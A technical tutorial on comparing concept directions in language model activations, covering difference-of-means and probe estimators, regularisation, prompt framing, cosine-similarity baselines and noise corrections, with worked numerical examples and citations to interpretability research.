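# Comparing concept directions in language model representations: similarity measures and cross-decoding tests

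## Concept directions and what it means for two of them to agree

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review. It can be used as a detector, which scores text for the concept, or as a control, which pushes the model's output toward the concept when added to the activations. Different groups may extract directions for the same concept from different data, such as a truth direction from sentences about cities and another from arithmetic, so researchers need to check whether the two vectors represent the same thing. This matters in practice because a detector trained on one kind of text is useful on another only if it still detects the right concept there.

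### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is typically several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector: each adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, layer *l* does this:

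$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

If a vector enters a layer as (1, 0), and the attention block adds (0, 2) and the feed-forward block adds (1, −1), the vector leaves as (2, 1). This running sum is the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token position. A sentence therefore has many activations, and a direction found at layer 15 on the closing full stop may not represent the same concept at layer 30 or on any other token.

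### A concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak one, in which some features do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week around a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version can't be refuted, because any feature without a direction may just be one that the claim doesn't cover. The survey proposes making the claim about one feature at a time, in a specific model, at a specific place in it and over a specific body of data. In that form it is a working hypothesis that provides a method for finding a vector and can be refuted by a test.

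The recipe for finding a concept direction is easiest to explain if we treat an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept in the text, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) does. Suppose we have many true statements and many false ones that are alike in everything else. We average the activations for each group and subtract the false average from the true one. The vectors for city names, grammar and length cancel because they occur equally in both averages, leaving the vector for "true" minus the vector for "false". Most of the difficulty is in making the two groups alike in everything except truth.

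### From labelled statements to vectors

A task set is a labelled collection of examples used to extract or test a direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made theirs from simple statements with a fixed template, such as "The city of X is in Y", and wrote further sets about the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation and produced the following values for four statements about cities.

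| Statement | Label | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |

The true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). Subtracting gives (2, 0), the difference of means.

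A logistic-regression probe trained on the same labels gives a different direction. It assigns an activation *h* the probability σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) of being true, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit these probabilities to the labels, and the weight vector *w* is the probe direction. When a straight line can separate the classes perfectly, as it can here, training without a penalty on large weights tends toward the separator with the widest gap between the classes, which puts *w* along (1, −1). Both true statements then score 2 and both false ones score 0, whereas the difference of means gives Paris and Hanoi the same score. The probe direction tilts away from the difference of means because the activations within each class spread out along (1, 1), which interferes with classification.

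A steering vector is any vector added to activations to push the output toward a concept. The difference of means is often used as one. For example, adding (2, 0) to the average false activation (1, 1) produces the average true one, (3, 1). To test whether such a change affects the model's behaviour, Marks and Tegmark put the words "This statement is:" after a statement, add a vector to the activations over the end of that statement, and measure the change in the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The best vector for reading a concept need not be the best for changing it, because a direction can predict a concept well by using variation that merely accompanies it, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

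So the same four statements have yielded two truth directions. Anyone comparing directions from different task sets therefore first needs to know that the same method produced both.

### The quantities in a comparison

- The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For the Tokyo statement and the probe direction it is 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, which is the probe's score for that statement (apart from the constant *b*).
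- Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel), and counts every dimension equally. For (2, 0) and (1, −1) it is 2 / (2 × 1.41) = 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.
- Covariance measures how far two coordinates rise and fall together: it is the average product of their deviations from their own means. In the table the first coordinate has variance 2 (its covariance with itself), the second has variance 1, and the covariance between them is 1. The matrix that collects these numbers determines how widely the data spread in any direction.
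- The first principal component is the direction in which the data spread most; each later one is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those before it. In the table the first component points along (0.85, 0.53) and accounts for 87% of the variance, and neither truth direction lies along it.
- A linear subspace is everything one can reach by scaling and adding a few given vectors, in other words a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue through the origin. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) generate a plane that contains (3, −2, 0) but not (3, −2, 1).
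- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. The table has four true–false pairs. The difference of means orders three correctly and ties on one, for an AUROC of 3.5 / 4 = 0.875, and the probe direction reaches 1. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the ordering is reversed.

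### Three claims inside "the same concept"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a representation linear: that the concept occupies a one-dimensional subspace, that a linear probe can measure it, or that adding a vector can change it. Saying that two directions stand for "the same concept" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the two vectors point the same way, that they rank examples the same way (a statement that scores high on one scores high on the other), or that adding either one to the model's activations changes its output in the same way.

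If the vectors were exactly parallel, the other two agreements would follow, though for steering this also assumes the vectors have equal lengths. Directions from different data are almost never exactly parallel, and when they aren't, none of the three agreements implies another, as a two-dimensional example can show.

The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) look nearly identical by cosine similarity, which is 0.98, because they share a first coordinate much larger than their second. Suppose the activations in some task set are (5, −10), (5, 0) and (5, 10), so that they vary only in the second coordinate. Their dot products with the first vector are 4, 5 and 6, and with the second vector 6, 5 and 4, so the two vectors rank the activations in opposite orders. If the model's later layers also respond only to the second coordinate, adding one vector to an activation moves the output in the opposite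 direction from adding the other.

Two directions can also rank examples the same way when the angle between them is large. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 10) have a cosine of 0.10, yet both give the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) the scores 1, 2 and 3, so their AUROC is the same whatever the labels are. Steering with the two vectors can still have different effects, because adding (1, 10) moves the second coordinate to a value that no example had, and we can't predict from the scores how the later layers will respond.

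Suppose the later layers respond only to the first coordinate. Then (1, 5) and (1, −5) have the same effect on the output, even though their cosine is −0.92 and they rank examples that differ only in the second coordinate in opposite orders.

The outcome in these cases depends on the task-relevant subspace, meaning the few dimensions that matter for the task. Dimensions can matter in two ways. The dimensions along which the data vary determine how a direction ranks examples, while the dimensions to which the output responds determine what adding the direction does. These two sets may overlap heavily or hardly at all, so a claim about task-relevant dimensions has to specify which set it refers to.

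The angle also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the second coordinate is measured in units a tenth the size, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that a cosine requires a notion of angle but a difference of means does not, so the geometry comes from the evidence rather than the hypothesis. For the last layer, Park and colleagues show that training does not determine the angles either, because one can transform the activations and the model's output word vectors together without changing any output probability. They then construct an inner product (a rule for computing dot products, and hence angles) under which the vector that reads a concept and the vector that changes it coincide. This would partly connect the three claims. But it rests on idealized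 conditions, and Lee and colleagues note that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas probing and steering tend to work best at intermediate ones.

### One variable behind both directions

The claim people care about is often stronger than any of the three. It is that the model has a single internal variable for truth, which both directions track. Park and colleagues define a concept as a latent (unobserved) variable that the context causes and that is in turn a cause of the output. Lee and colleagues separate the two corresponding questions of whether a feature becomes readable in the activations and whether later computation uses it. For the one-variable claim to hold, both must be true, and the variable must be the same one in both task sets. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible reason why a model would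 have such a variable. In text where factual statements tend to occur alongside other factual statements, tracking whether the text so far is true helps to predict what comes next.

Two concept directions can point the same way, rank examples the same way and have the same effect on the output without either one isolating a single variable in the model. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from closely related features such as being commonly believed. Suppose a model has one variable for truth and another for common belief, each with its own vector. If the two always occur together in statements about cities, subtracting the average representation of the false statements from that of the true ones gives the sum of both vectors. Statements about Spanish words would give the same sum if the two also always occur together there, so the two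 directions would agree in all three ways. Detecting that there are two variables would require examples where they differ, such as popular misconceptions.

Disagreement between two directions is just as inconclusive, because they can differ even when they track the same underlying variable. Park and colleagues note that if the French text in a sample were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up that correlation as well. Two task sets with different accidental correlations can therefore yield different directions for one variable, each skewed by the correlation in its own set. Small samples also add noise to the estimates.

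### The order of work

A comparison starts with arithmetic on recorded activations, which takes little compute. Interventions on the running model come last, because an effect on the output is hard to interpret while an ordinary confound could still explain it.

1. Extract both directions by the same method, at the same layer and token position. Match the framing as well, meaning the wording around the task text that evokes one side of the contrast.
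2. Measure the angle, and set the cosine beside the split-half agreement, which is the cosine between two directions built in the same way from disjoint halves of one task set. A direction that barely agrees with itself cannot be expected to agree with another.
3. Weight the comparison by the data. The Mahalanobis cosine, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, apply to probes, brings the covariance of the test data into the dot product and equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. If the concept has several directions, compare subspaces.
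4. Cross-decode: train a probe on one task set and test it, unchanged, on another.
5. Control for confounds. Vary the wording that the two task sets share, or apply concept erasure, which removes from the activations the directions that let a linear probe read some rival concept, and check whether the agreement survives.
6. Intervene. Add each direction to the activations at a comparable strength, and compare what happens to the output, including on text that has nothing to do with the concept.

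## Extracting the two directions

A large angle between a truth direction from cities and one from arithmetic may mean that the model represents truth differently in the two domains. It may also arise because the directions were extracted with different estimators (formulas that turn labelled activations into a vector), different framings, or activations from different tokens or layers. Changing either the estimator or the framing can turn a direction by more than 60 degrees even when the items stay the same, so a large angle between two published directions means little until we know how each was extracted.

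The two extractions should differ only in the choice under study. To test whether a truth direction carries over from cities to arithmetic, one changes the items but keeps the same estimator, regularisation, framing, token position, pooling and layer. To test whether the wording matters, one changes only the framing.

### Why a probe and a difference of means disagree

Call the difference of means $\Delta\mu$. A probe tilts away from it, as in the four statements about cities, because of the scatter within each class. The pooled within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ measures this scatter: it is the covariance of the activations around their own class mean, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size. The Fisher discriminant corrects the mean difference for it:

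$$w_{\text{LDA}} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

The linear discriminant analysis (LDA) direction *w* maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance in the score *w*·*h*. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression converges to the same direction given enough data.

For a two-dimensional example, keep the class means of the four statements about cities, (3, 1) for true and (1, 1) for false, but imagine a much larger set of statements with more varied scatter:

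$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_W^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad w_{\text{LDA}} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about truth. The probe still gives it a negative weight because the two coordinates are positively correlated within each class, and subtracting some of the second removes noise from the first. The class means are 2 standard deviations apart along Δμ and 2.83 apart along the probe direction. For Gaussian classes, this raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98, but it also turns the direction 27 degrees away from Δμ.

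One can get back from the probe to the mean difference by multiplying it by the covariance of the data. Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014, in work on brain recordings, that this product gives the pattern of activity that corresponds to a linear probe, and Sadeghi and Becker apply their result to the Fisher discriminant. Let $\Sigma_h$ be the covariance of all the activations regardless of class, and π the share of positive examples. The total covariance is the scatter within the classes plus the scatter that the gap between the class means produces:

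$$\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$$

Multiplying by $w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ turns the first term into Δμ and the second into a multiple of Δμ:

$$\Sigma_h\,w_{\text{LDA}} = \Delta\mu + \pi(1-\pi)\,g\,\Delta\mu$$

Here *g* is the dot product of Δμ and the probe, which is the gap between the average scores of the two classes. Since π and *g* are single numbers, the result is parallel to Δμ. In the example, with equally many true and false statements, $\Sigma_h$ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by (4, −2) gives (6, 0), which is three times Δμ.

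So the probe is a filter, a set of weights that extracts the concept from noisy activations, while Δμ is the change in the activations that goes with the concept. A large probe weight doesn't show that its coordinate changes with the concept, as the −2 above illustrates. Multiplying a Fisher probe by the covariance of its own training activations makes it comparable to a mean difference published by another group. This conversion is exact only if the probe was trained without regularisation, which is rare.

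### Regularisation and the directions in between

$\Sigma_W$ has a row and a column for each of several thousand dimensions, and researchers usually have fewer examples than that. The matrix then has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant λ to its diagonal, where *I* is the identity matrix:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The original four statements already have this problem. Within each class they vary only along (1, 1), so all four entries of $\Sigma_W$ are 1 and the matrix can't be inverted. With λ added to the diagonal, the formula gives the direction (1 + λ, −1).

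| λ | Direction | Cosine with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | (1, −1) | 0.71 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.89 |
| 10 | (11, −1) | 0.996 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 1 |

The first row is the widest-gap logistic probe for these statements and the last is their difference of means, so the two truth directions are the ends of one continuous family. If a paper reports a probe without its regularisation, readers can't tell where in this family the probe lies.

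The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in one of their models and between 4,000 and 7,000 in another. With λ = 1, the first model would yield something close to the plain mean difference and the second an almost unregularised discriminant. Two directions are comparable if λ is the same multiple of τ for each. The penalty in logistic regression also depends on scale, since multiplying every activation by ten makes a fixed penalty on the squared weights effectively a hundred times weaker.

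### How far apart the two estimators land

Sadeghi and Becker measured reading and steering across the whole family in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed 13 regularised directions, with λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, added Δμ as the end point, and used each direction as a probe on held-out examples and as a steering vector. The concepts were truthfulness, with true and false answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, with positive and negative Yelp reviews. They defined the steering effect as the gain in likelihood of the true answer over the best false one for truthfulness, and as the gain of positive words over negative ones for sentiment.

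Stronger steering changes more than the target concept, so comparing directions at equal strength could favour whichever one disturbs the model most. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions' steering effects at an equal level of side effects. They measured side effects by how far steering shifted the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another). They set the level to the shift that Δμ causes at one modest strength.

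Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 at Δμ. Steering worked best at much larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had only 21%, 25% and 64% of the steering effect of Δμ in the three models. The angle between the probe directions and Δμ explains much of this gap. Directions at the probe end had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and within the budget they could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as Δμ. If the output responds mainly to the part of the push that lies along Δμ, most of the push along a probe direction has little effect.

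Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of six directions. For each combination of layer, model and concept, they grouped the best probing direction with any others within one standard error of it, and did the same for steering. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the steering group was closer to the mean difference, Δμ, than the probing group was, though the two groups overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where Δμ hardly steers the model.

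The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent. The result also concerns the closed-form family, not trained logistic probes. Although the best steering directions lay nearer the mean difference, Δμ, than the best probes did, Δμ itself did not always steer better than the best probe. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as Δμ, but much of that depended on the texts. Sadeghi and Becker had estimated the directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered on a 24-word opening with a closing phrase. When they used the short text for both, the direction at τ fell from 76–100% of the effect of Δμ to 22–54%. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts instead weakened Δμ so much that the direction at τ steered 1.3 times as well. Even there, the best steering directions lay further toward Δμ than the best probes.

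Other measurements suggest that the choice of estimator often matters little. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared steering vectors extracted by logistic regression with the difference of means from the same data. Averaged over layers, the cosine similarity between the two vectors for compassion was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen.

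The two sets of results can both hold because a probe turns away from Δμ only as far as this helps separate the classes, given the scatter in the data, and as far as the regularisation allows. Herbster and colleagues had the model answer the same prompts under opposite system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), for example to report a failure truthfully or to deflect, and averaged the activations over each whole response. Responses written under opposite instructions differ throughout, so the classes lie far apart relative to their scatter, and turning the probe away from Δμ would barely improve the separation. In the TruthfulQA and Yelp data, by contrast, Δμ separates the classes much less well than the best probe does. Herbster and colleagues explain their exception, Qwen, in a similar way. Its honest and dishonest responses overlap more, so the classifier's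 boundary rotates to separate them.

The size of the training set probably contributes too. For honesty, 50 scenarios give 100 averaged activations, which vary around their class means in at most 98 dimensions, and a logistic probe's direction can differ from Δμ only within those dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker estimated their truthfulness directions from 2,944 answers. Herbster and colleagues also penalized large weights, which moves the probe's direction closer to Δμ. With balanced classes, a strong enough penalty brings the two directions arbitrarily close. Neither group varied these factors separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

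Before comparing directions from two task sets, it helps to compute both a probe and a mean difference on each set and measure the cosine between the two. A probe from one set and a mean difference from another may well represent the same concept even if their cosine is 0.3, since Sadeghi and Becker found cosines in that range between two directions from the same data.

### Framing and items

A difference-of-means direction needs two contrasting sets of inputs, which researchers often create by putting different wording around the same text. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured what the wording contributes to directions for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that somebody is testing it. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use. One evaluation framing describes a supervised trial whose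 transcripts go to human overseers, and one ordinary-use framing describes a private chat that nobody records. Noël put identical task text inside every framing and computed a difference of means for each of the 36 possible pairs of evaluation and ordinary-use framings, in ten models from four families.

Two directions built from the same pair of framings, using disjoint halves of the items, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. These cosines come from activations pooled over all the prompt's tokens, which the framing might dominate simply because it contributes many tokens. But the gap was just as wide at the last token alone, where the cosines were 0.9835 and 0.3520.

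Noël also divided the variance among the directions by source: 27.3% was common to all the framings, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. If all the directions have about the same length, two that share neither framing should have a cosine near 0.27. Two that share the evaluation framing should have one near 0.67 (27.3% plus 39.9%), and two that share the deployment framing near 0.59. For any one direction, 25 of the other 35 share neither framing with it, five share its evaluation framing and five its deployment framing. The weighted average is 0.375, in line with the measured 0.37. Two laboratories that each write their own prompts would share neither framing, so they should expect a cosine closer to 0.27.

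A split-half agreement of 0.9995 measures only how well a direction reproduces under one particular wording. Models may still have a representation of being tested. A quarter of the variance is common to every framing, and that part may be the concept or something else that all six contrasts share. The six framings per side were also designed rather than sampled from what researchers write.

Prompt format had a similar effect when Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted steering vectors for 36 behaviours from multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B Chat. The seven prompt types differed in whether they had an instruction before the question, five worked examples before it, or the answer letter already filled in. Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. With 200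 to 500 training samples, vectors from the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99 with one another, so sampling noise can't explain the spread. Yet vectors from all seven types steered about equally well on average, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. A low cosine between two steering vectors therefore doesn't rule out similar effects.

Whether the items matter as much as the framing depends on how a group builds its contrast. In Noël's design, the contrast is the framing, which is the same for every item, so further items add almost nothing. The direction from a single item has a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. In Archit Manek's released contrastive sets for evaluation awareness, the items vary in surface form, and the direction is an average over 204 questions with the answer letter swapped. When Noël applied the same measurement to these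 sets, a single item gave a cosine of 0.138, while the split-half agreement was 0.931.

For a set like Manek's, two groups should use the same number of items and check that each direction is stable at that size. When a set's framing is constant, a large number of items gives false reassurance, because the direction may still reflect the wording rather than the concept. To avoid this, a group needs to write several framings for both sides of the contrast and average over them.

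### Token position, pooling and layer

Some of the spread that Braun and colleagues found comes from the token position where they recorded activations. When the prompt already included the answer letter, they recorded the activation at that letter, where the model predicts what follows the answer. Otherwise, they recorded it at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer itself. These different computations yield different vectors even for the same behaviour. Among three very similar prompt types that all included the answer letter, the cosines between vectors ranged from 0.61 to 0.86.

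Pooling, the method of combining a text's tokens, has to be the same for both directions and in both extraction and testing. Sadeghi and Becker estimated directions at the last token, then used them to score every token of a text and kept the highest score. This lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and concept. When they instead averaged each text's activations and estimated new directions from the averages, the AUROC rose or fell by at most 0.016. Applying a last-token direction to other tokens therefore did more harm than averaging.

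Smaller details can matter too, and papers often omit them. Noël wrote 12 variants of one published pipeline, all consistent with its description. They differed, for instance, in how they encoded line breaks and whether they dropped the start-of-text marker and tokens containing only spaces. The choice of variant accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the evaluation-awareness score, more than any other single factor. At one stage, a spreadsheet file had changed the line-break encoding, which altered the tokens enough to reverse the sign of a main result. These results concern a score rather than the angle between directions, but the same details determine which activations go into the average. Running both task sets through the same code is therefore safest.

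Both directions should also come from the same layer, because taking the cosine between directions from different layers mixes a difference in depth with a difference in concept. Probe accuracy is a poor guide to choosing that layer. For truthfulness in LLaMA, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.960 at every depth they tested from layer 10 to layer 28, while the steering effect of Δμ fell from 0.455 to 0.011. If two task sets seem to favour different layers, one can extract both directions at both layers and compare them at each.

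### Whether the examples agree with one another

Even with every choice matched, a difference of means may be an average of example-level differences that have little in common. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the work on the 36 behaviours, defines a check for this, which the thesis calls directional agreement. For each question *i*, take the activation with the answer that matches the behaviour minus the activation with the other answer. Call this difference $\delta_i$ and the mean of all *N* differences $\bar\delta$, which is the steering vector. The measure is the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean:

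$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\delta_i,\bar\delta)$$

It equals 1 if every example moves the activation in the same direction and is close to 0 if many differences point in unrelated directions.

Braun and colleagues found that coherence predicts how reliably a vector steers. They added each of the 36 vectors at layer 13 and measured, on 500 held-out questions, how much this shifted the model toward the answer matching the behaviour. Behaviours with higher coherence showed a larger average shift and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Steering backfired on about a third of all questions, and on between 3% and 50% for individual behaviours. This may be because a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly, or because the training questions don't isolate the behaviour. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and it comes from one fairly old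 model tested on multiple-choice questions.

Coherence and split-half agreement measure different things. Suppose 250 differences of equal length all have a cosine of 0.25 with one another. Each then has a cosine of about 0.50 with their mean, but if the differences are split randomly into two halves, the means of the halves have a cosine of 0.98 with each other. Averaging makes the direction stable without making it a good description of any one example. A comparison between task sets should report both measures for each direction, because a stable direction with low coherence may be useless for steering.

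The measure also depends on how one pairs the examples, as Braun notes, but the mean does not. In the four statements about cities, subtracting Chicago from Paris gives (2, 0), and so does subtracting Hanoi from Tokyo, for a coherence of 1. Swapping the partners gives (0, −2) and (4, 2). Their mean is still (2, 0), but the coherence falls to 0.45. Each pair should therefore match in everything except the concept. Data without natural pairs, such as Yelp reviews, need a different check. Braun and colleagues also measured how far apart the two classes lie along the difference of means, in units of the classes' standard deviation, and found that this separation also predicted steering success.

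A direction can have high coherence and still be specific to a narrow framing. In Noël's crossing, almost every item agrees with the direction from the full set, because every item appears in the same two pieces of wording. When that wording changes, the direction turns by 68 degrees on average.

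## Computing and reading the cosine similarity

The cosine between two directions found by the same method is easy to compute but harder to interpret. Suppose the truth directions estimated from statements about cities and from statements about arithmetic have a cosine of 0.5. That is high if cosines between directions for unrelated concepts rarely exceed 0.05, but low if two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of 0.95. Interpreting a cosine therefore requires a floor, which is the value for unrelated concepts in the same setup, and a ceiling, which is the value for two noisy estimates of one direction.

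### The chance level for random directions

Take two vectors in *d* dimensions with completely random orientations. Reversing one of them flips the sign of the cosine and is an equally likely draw, so the mean cosine is 0. To find the spread, turn the axes until one vector lies along an axis. The cosine is then a single coordinate of the other vector, scaled to length 1. The squares of its *d* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*:

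$$\text{sd}(\cos) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

At *d* = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution, in which about 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine similarity within three standard deviations of zero, which at this *d* is between −0.047 and 0.047.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used this baseline for three models that generate text and images with the same weights. For each concept, they built one steering vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another from 100 pairs of edited images. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, the cosine between the text and image vectors was 0.60 for colour, 0.47 for emotion and 0.14 for chaos, while the cosines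 for size, depth and left–right were within 0.03 of zero. The chaos cosine is nine standard deviations above chance by the random baseline, but it is still small, since only 2% (the square of the cosine) of either vector's squared length lies along the other.

### Why unrelated directions overlap more than random ones

Directions extracted from data don't have random orientations. Suppose we label the examples in a task set by coin flips and take the difference of means. The result is pure noise, but this noise is largest where the activations vary most. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their *i*-th principal component, two such noise directions from independent samples have a cosine with mean 0 and a larger variance:

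$$\text{Var}(\cos) \approx \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals *d* when the variance is equal in every direction and is smaller otherwise. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) makes the same point about word embeddings and proposes the inverse of the cosine's variance as a measure of effective dimensionality.

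With 100 effective dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.1, and the data don't have to be very lopsided for the effective dimension to fall that low. If one direction out of 4,096 accounts for 10% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly, the formula gives an effective dimension of 98. A cosine of 0.14 would then be unremarkable. The normal approximation also becomes inaccurate in the tails. *Axis Tour* (2024) derives this approximation on the condition that no single coordinate dominates the dot product. When one does, large cosines are more common than under a normal distribution.

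Each group can calculate $d_{\text{eff}}$ from its own activations, but the formula applies only to differences of means. An unregularised probe corrects for the covariance, so its noise is largest along the directions where the activations vary least, and its null distribution can be quite different.

### Nulls from the same pipeline

A better floor for the cosine comes from running the whole extraction on data in which the two directions have no concept in common. The simplest way is to shuffle the labels in each task set, extract both directions again, record their cosine, and repeat this many times. The activations, their covariance and the estimator all stay the same.

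*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles labels to find chance decoding accuracy. To test whether coding directions are parallel, it uses a different null, which permutes the activation dimensions separately in each condition. This null looks too lenient for comparing concept directions, because the permutation moves the high-variance coordinates to different places in each condition and so also removes the overlap that unrelated directions would have had.

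Shuffling can also be too strict. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering vectors, compares a vector with random directions, with directions inside the top eight principal components, and with averages of the paired differences after giving each difference a random sign. It warns that the sign-randomised directions may remain aligned with the real one. If every paired difference points almost the same way, random signs shorten the average but barely change its orientation, so it still lies close to the real direction or its opposite, however many pairs there are. In Noël's framing contrasts, where a single item already gives almost the same direction as the full set, a sign-randomised null would nearly always reproduce the direction it was supposed to test.

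In that situation it is better to extract directions for unrelated concepts, such as verb tense or formality, with the same template, token position and number of examples. These directions contain whatever the pipeline contributes to every contrast. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which concepts are unrelated. Nulls also differ in what they test. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that, for interventions on a model, a null that matches the covariance tests whether any typical direction would have the effect, while one with shuffled labels tests whether the fitting procedure alone would produce it.

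Using the same comparison group for two concepts can also make unrelated directions look similar. Suppose we compute directions for two emotions by subtracting the same neutral average from each emotion's average, and all three averages are independent noise of equal size. The neutral noise appears in both differences, so their dot product averages one unit of squared noise, while each difference has an average squared length of two units. The expected cosine is therefore about 0.5, even though neither direction contains any information about emotion.

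### The ceiling and how to correct for it

Write each estimated direction as a true direction plus noise, $\hat a = a + \varepsilon_a$ and $\hat b = b + \varepsilon_b$. If the noise is independent and spread over many dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to everything else. It adds almost nothing to the dot product but makes both vectors longer, which lowers the cosine:

$$\cos(\hat a,\hat b) \approx \frac{a\cdot b}{\sqrt{|a|^2+|\varepsilon_a|^2}\,\sqrt{|b|^2+|\varepsilon_b|^2}}$$

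Two estimates of *a* from disjoint halves of its task set contain the same *a* and independent noise of about the same size. Their cosine, the split-half agreement, is therefore

$$r_a \approx \frac{|a|^2}{|a|^2+|\varepsilon_a|^2}$$

and likewise for *b*. Substituting these into the previous formula and rearranging gives

$$\cos(a,b) \approx \frac{\cos(\hat a,\hat b)}{\sqrt{r_a\,r_b}}$$

The denominator, the geometric mean of the two split-half agreements, is the highest cosine we could expect if the true directions were identical. In 1904, Charles Spearman introduced the same correction for correlations between noisy measurements.

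Suppose the split-half agreements for two task sets are 0.81 and 0.64, and the direction from half of one set has a cosine of 0.54 with the direction from half of the other. The ceiling is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, so the corrected cosine is 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75.

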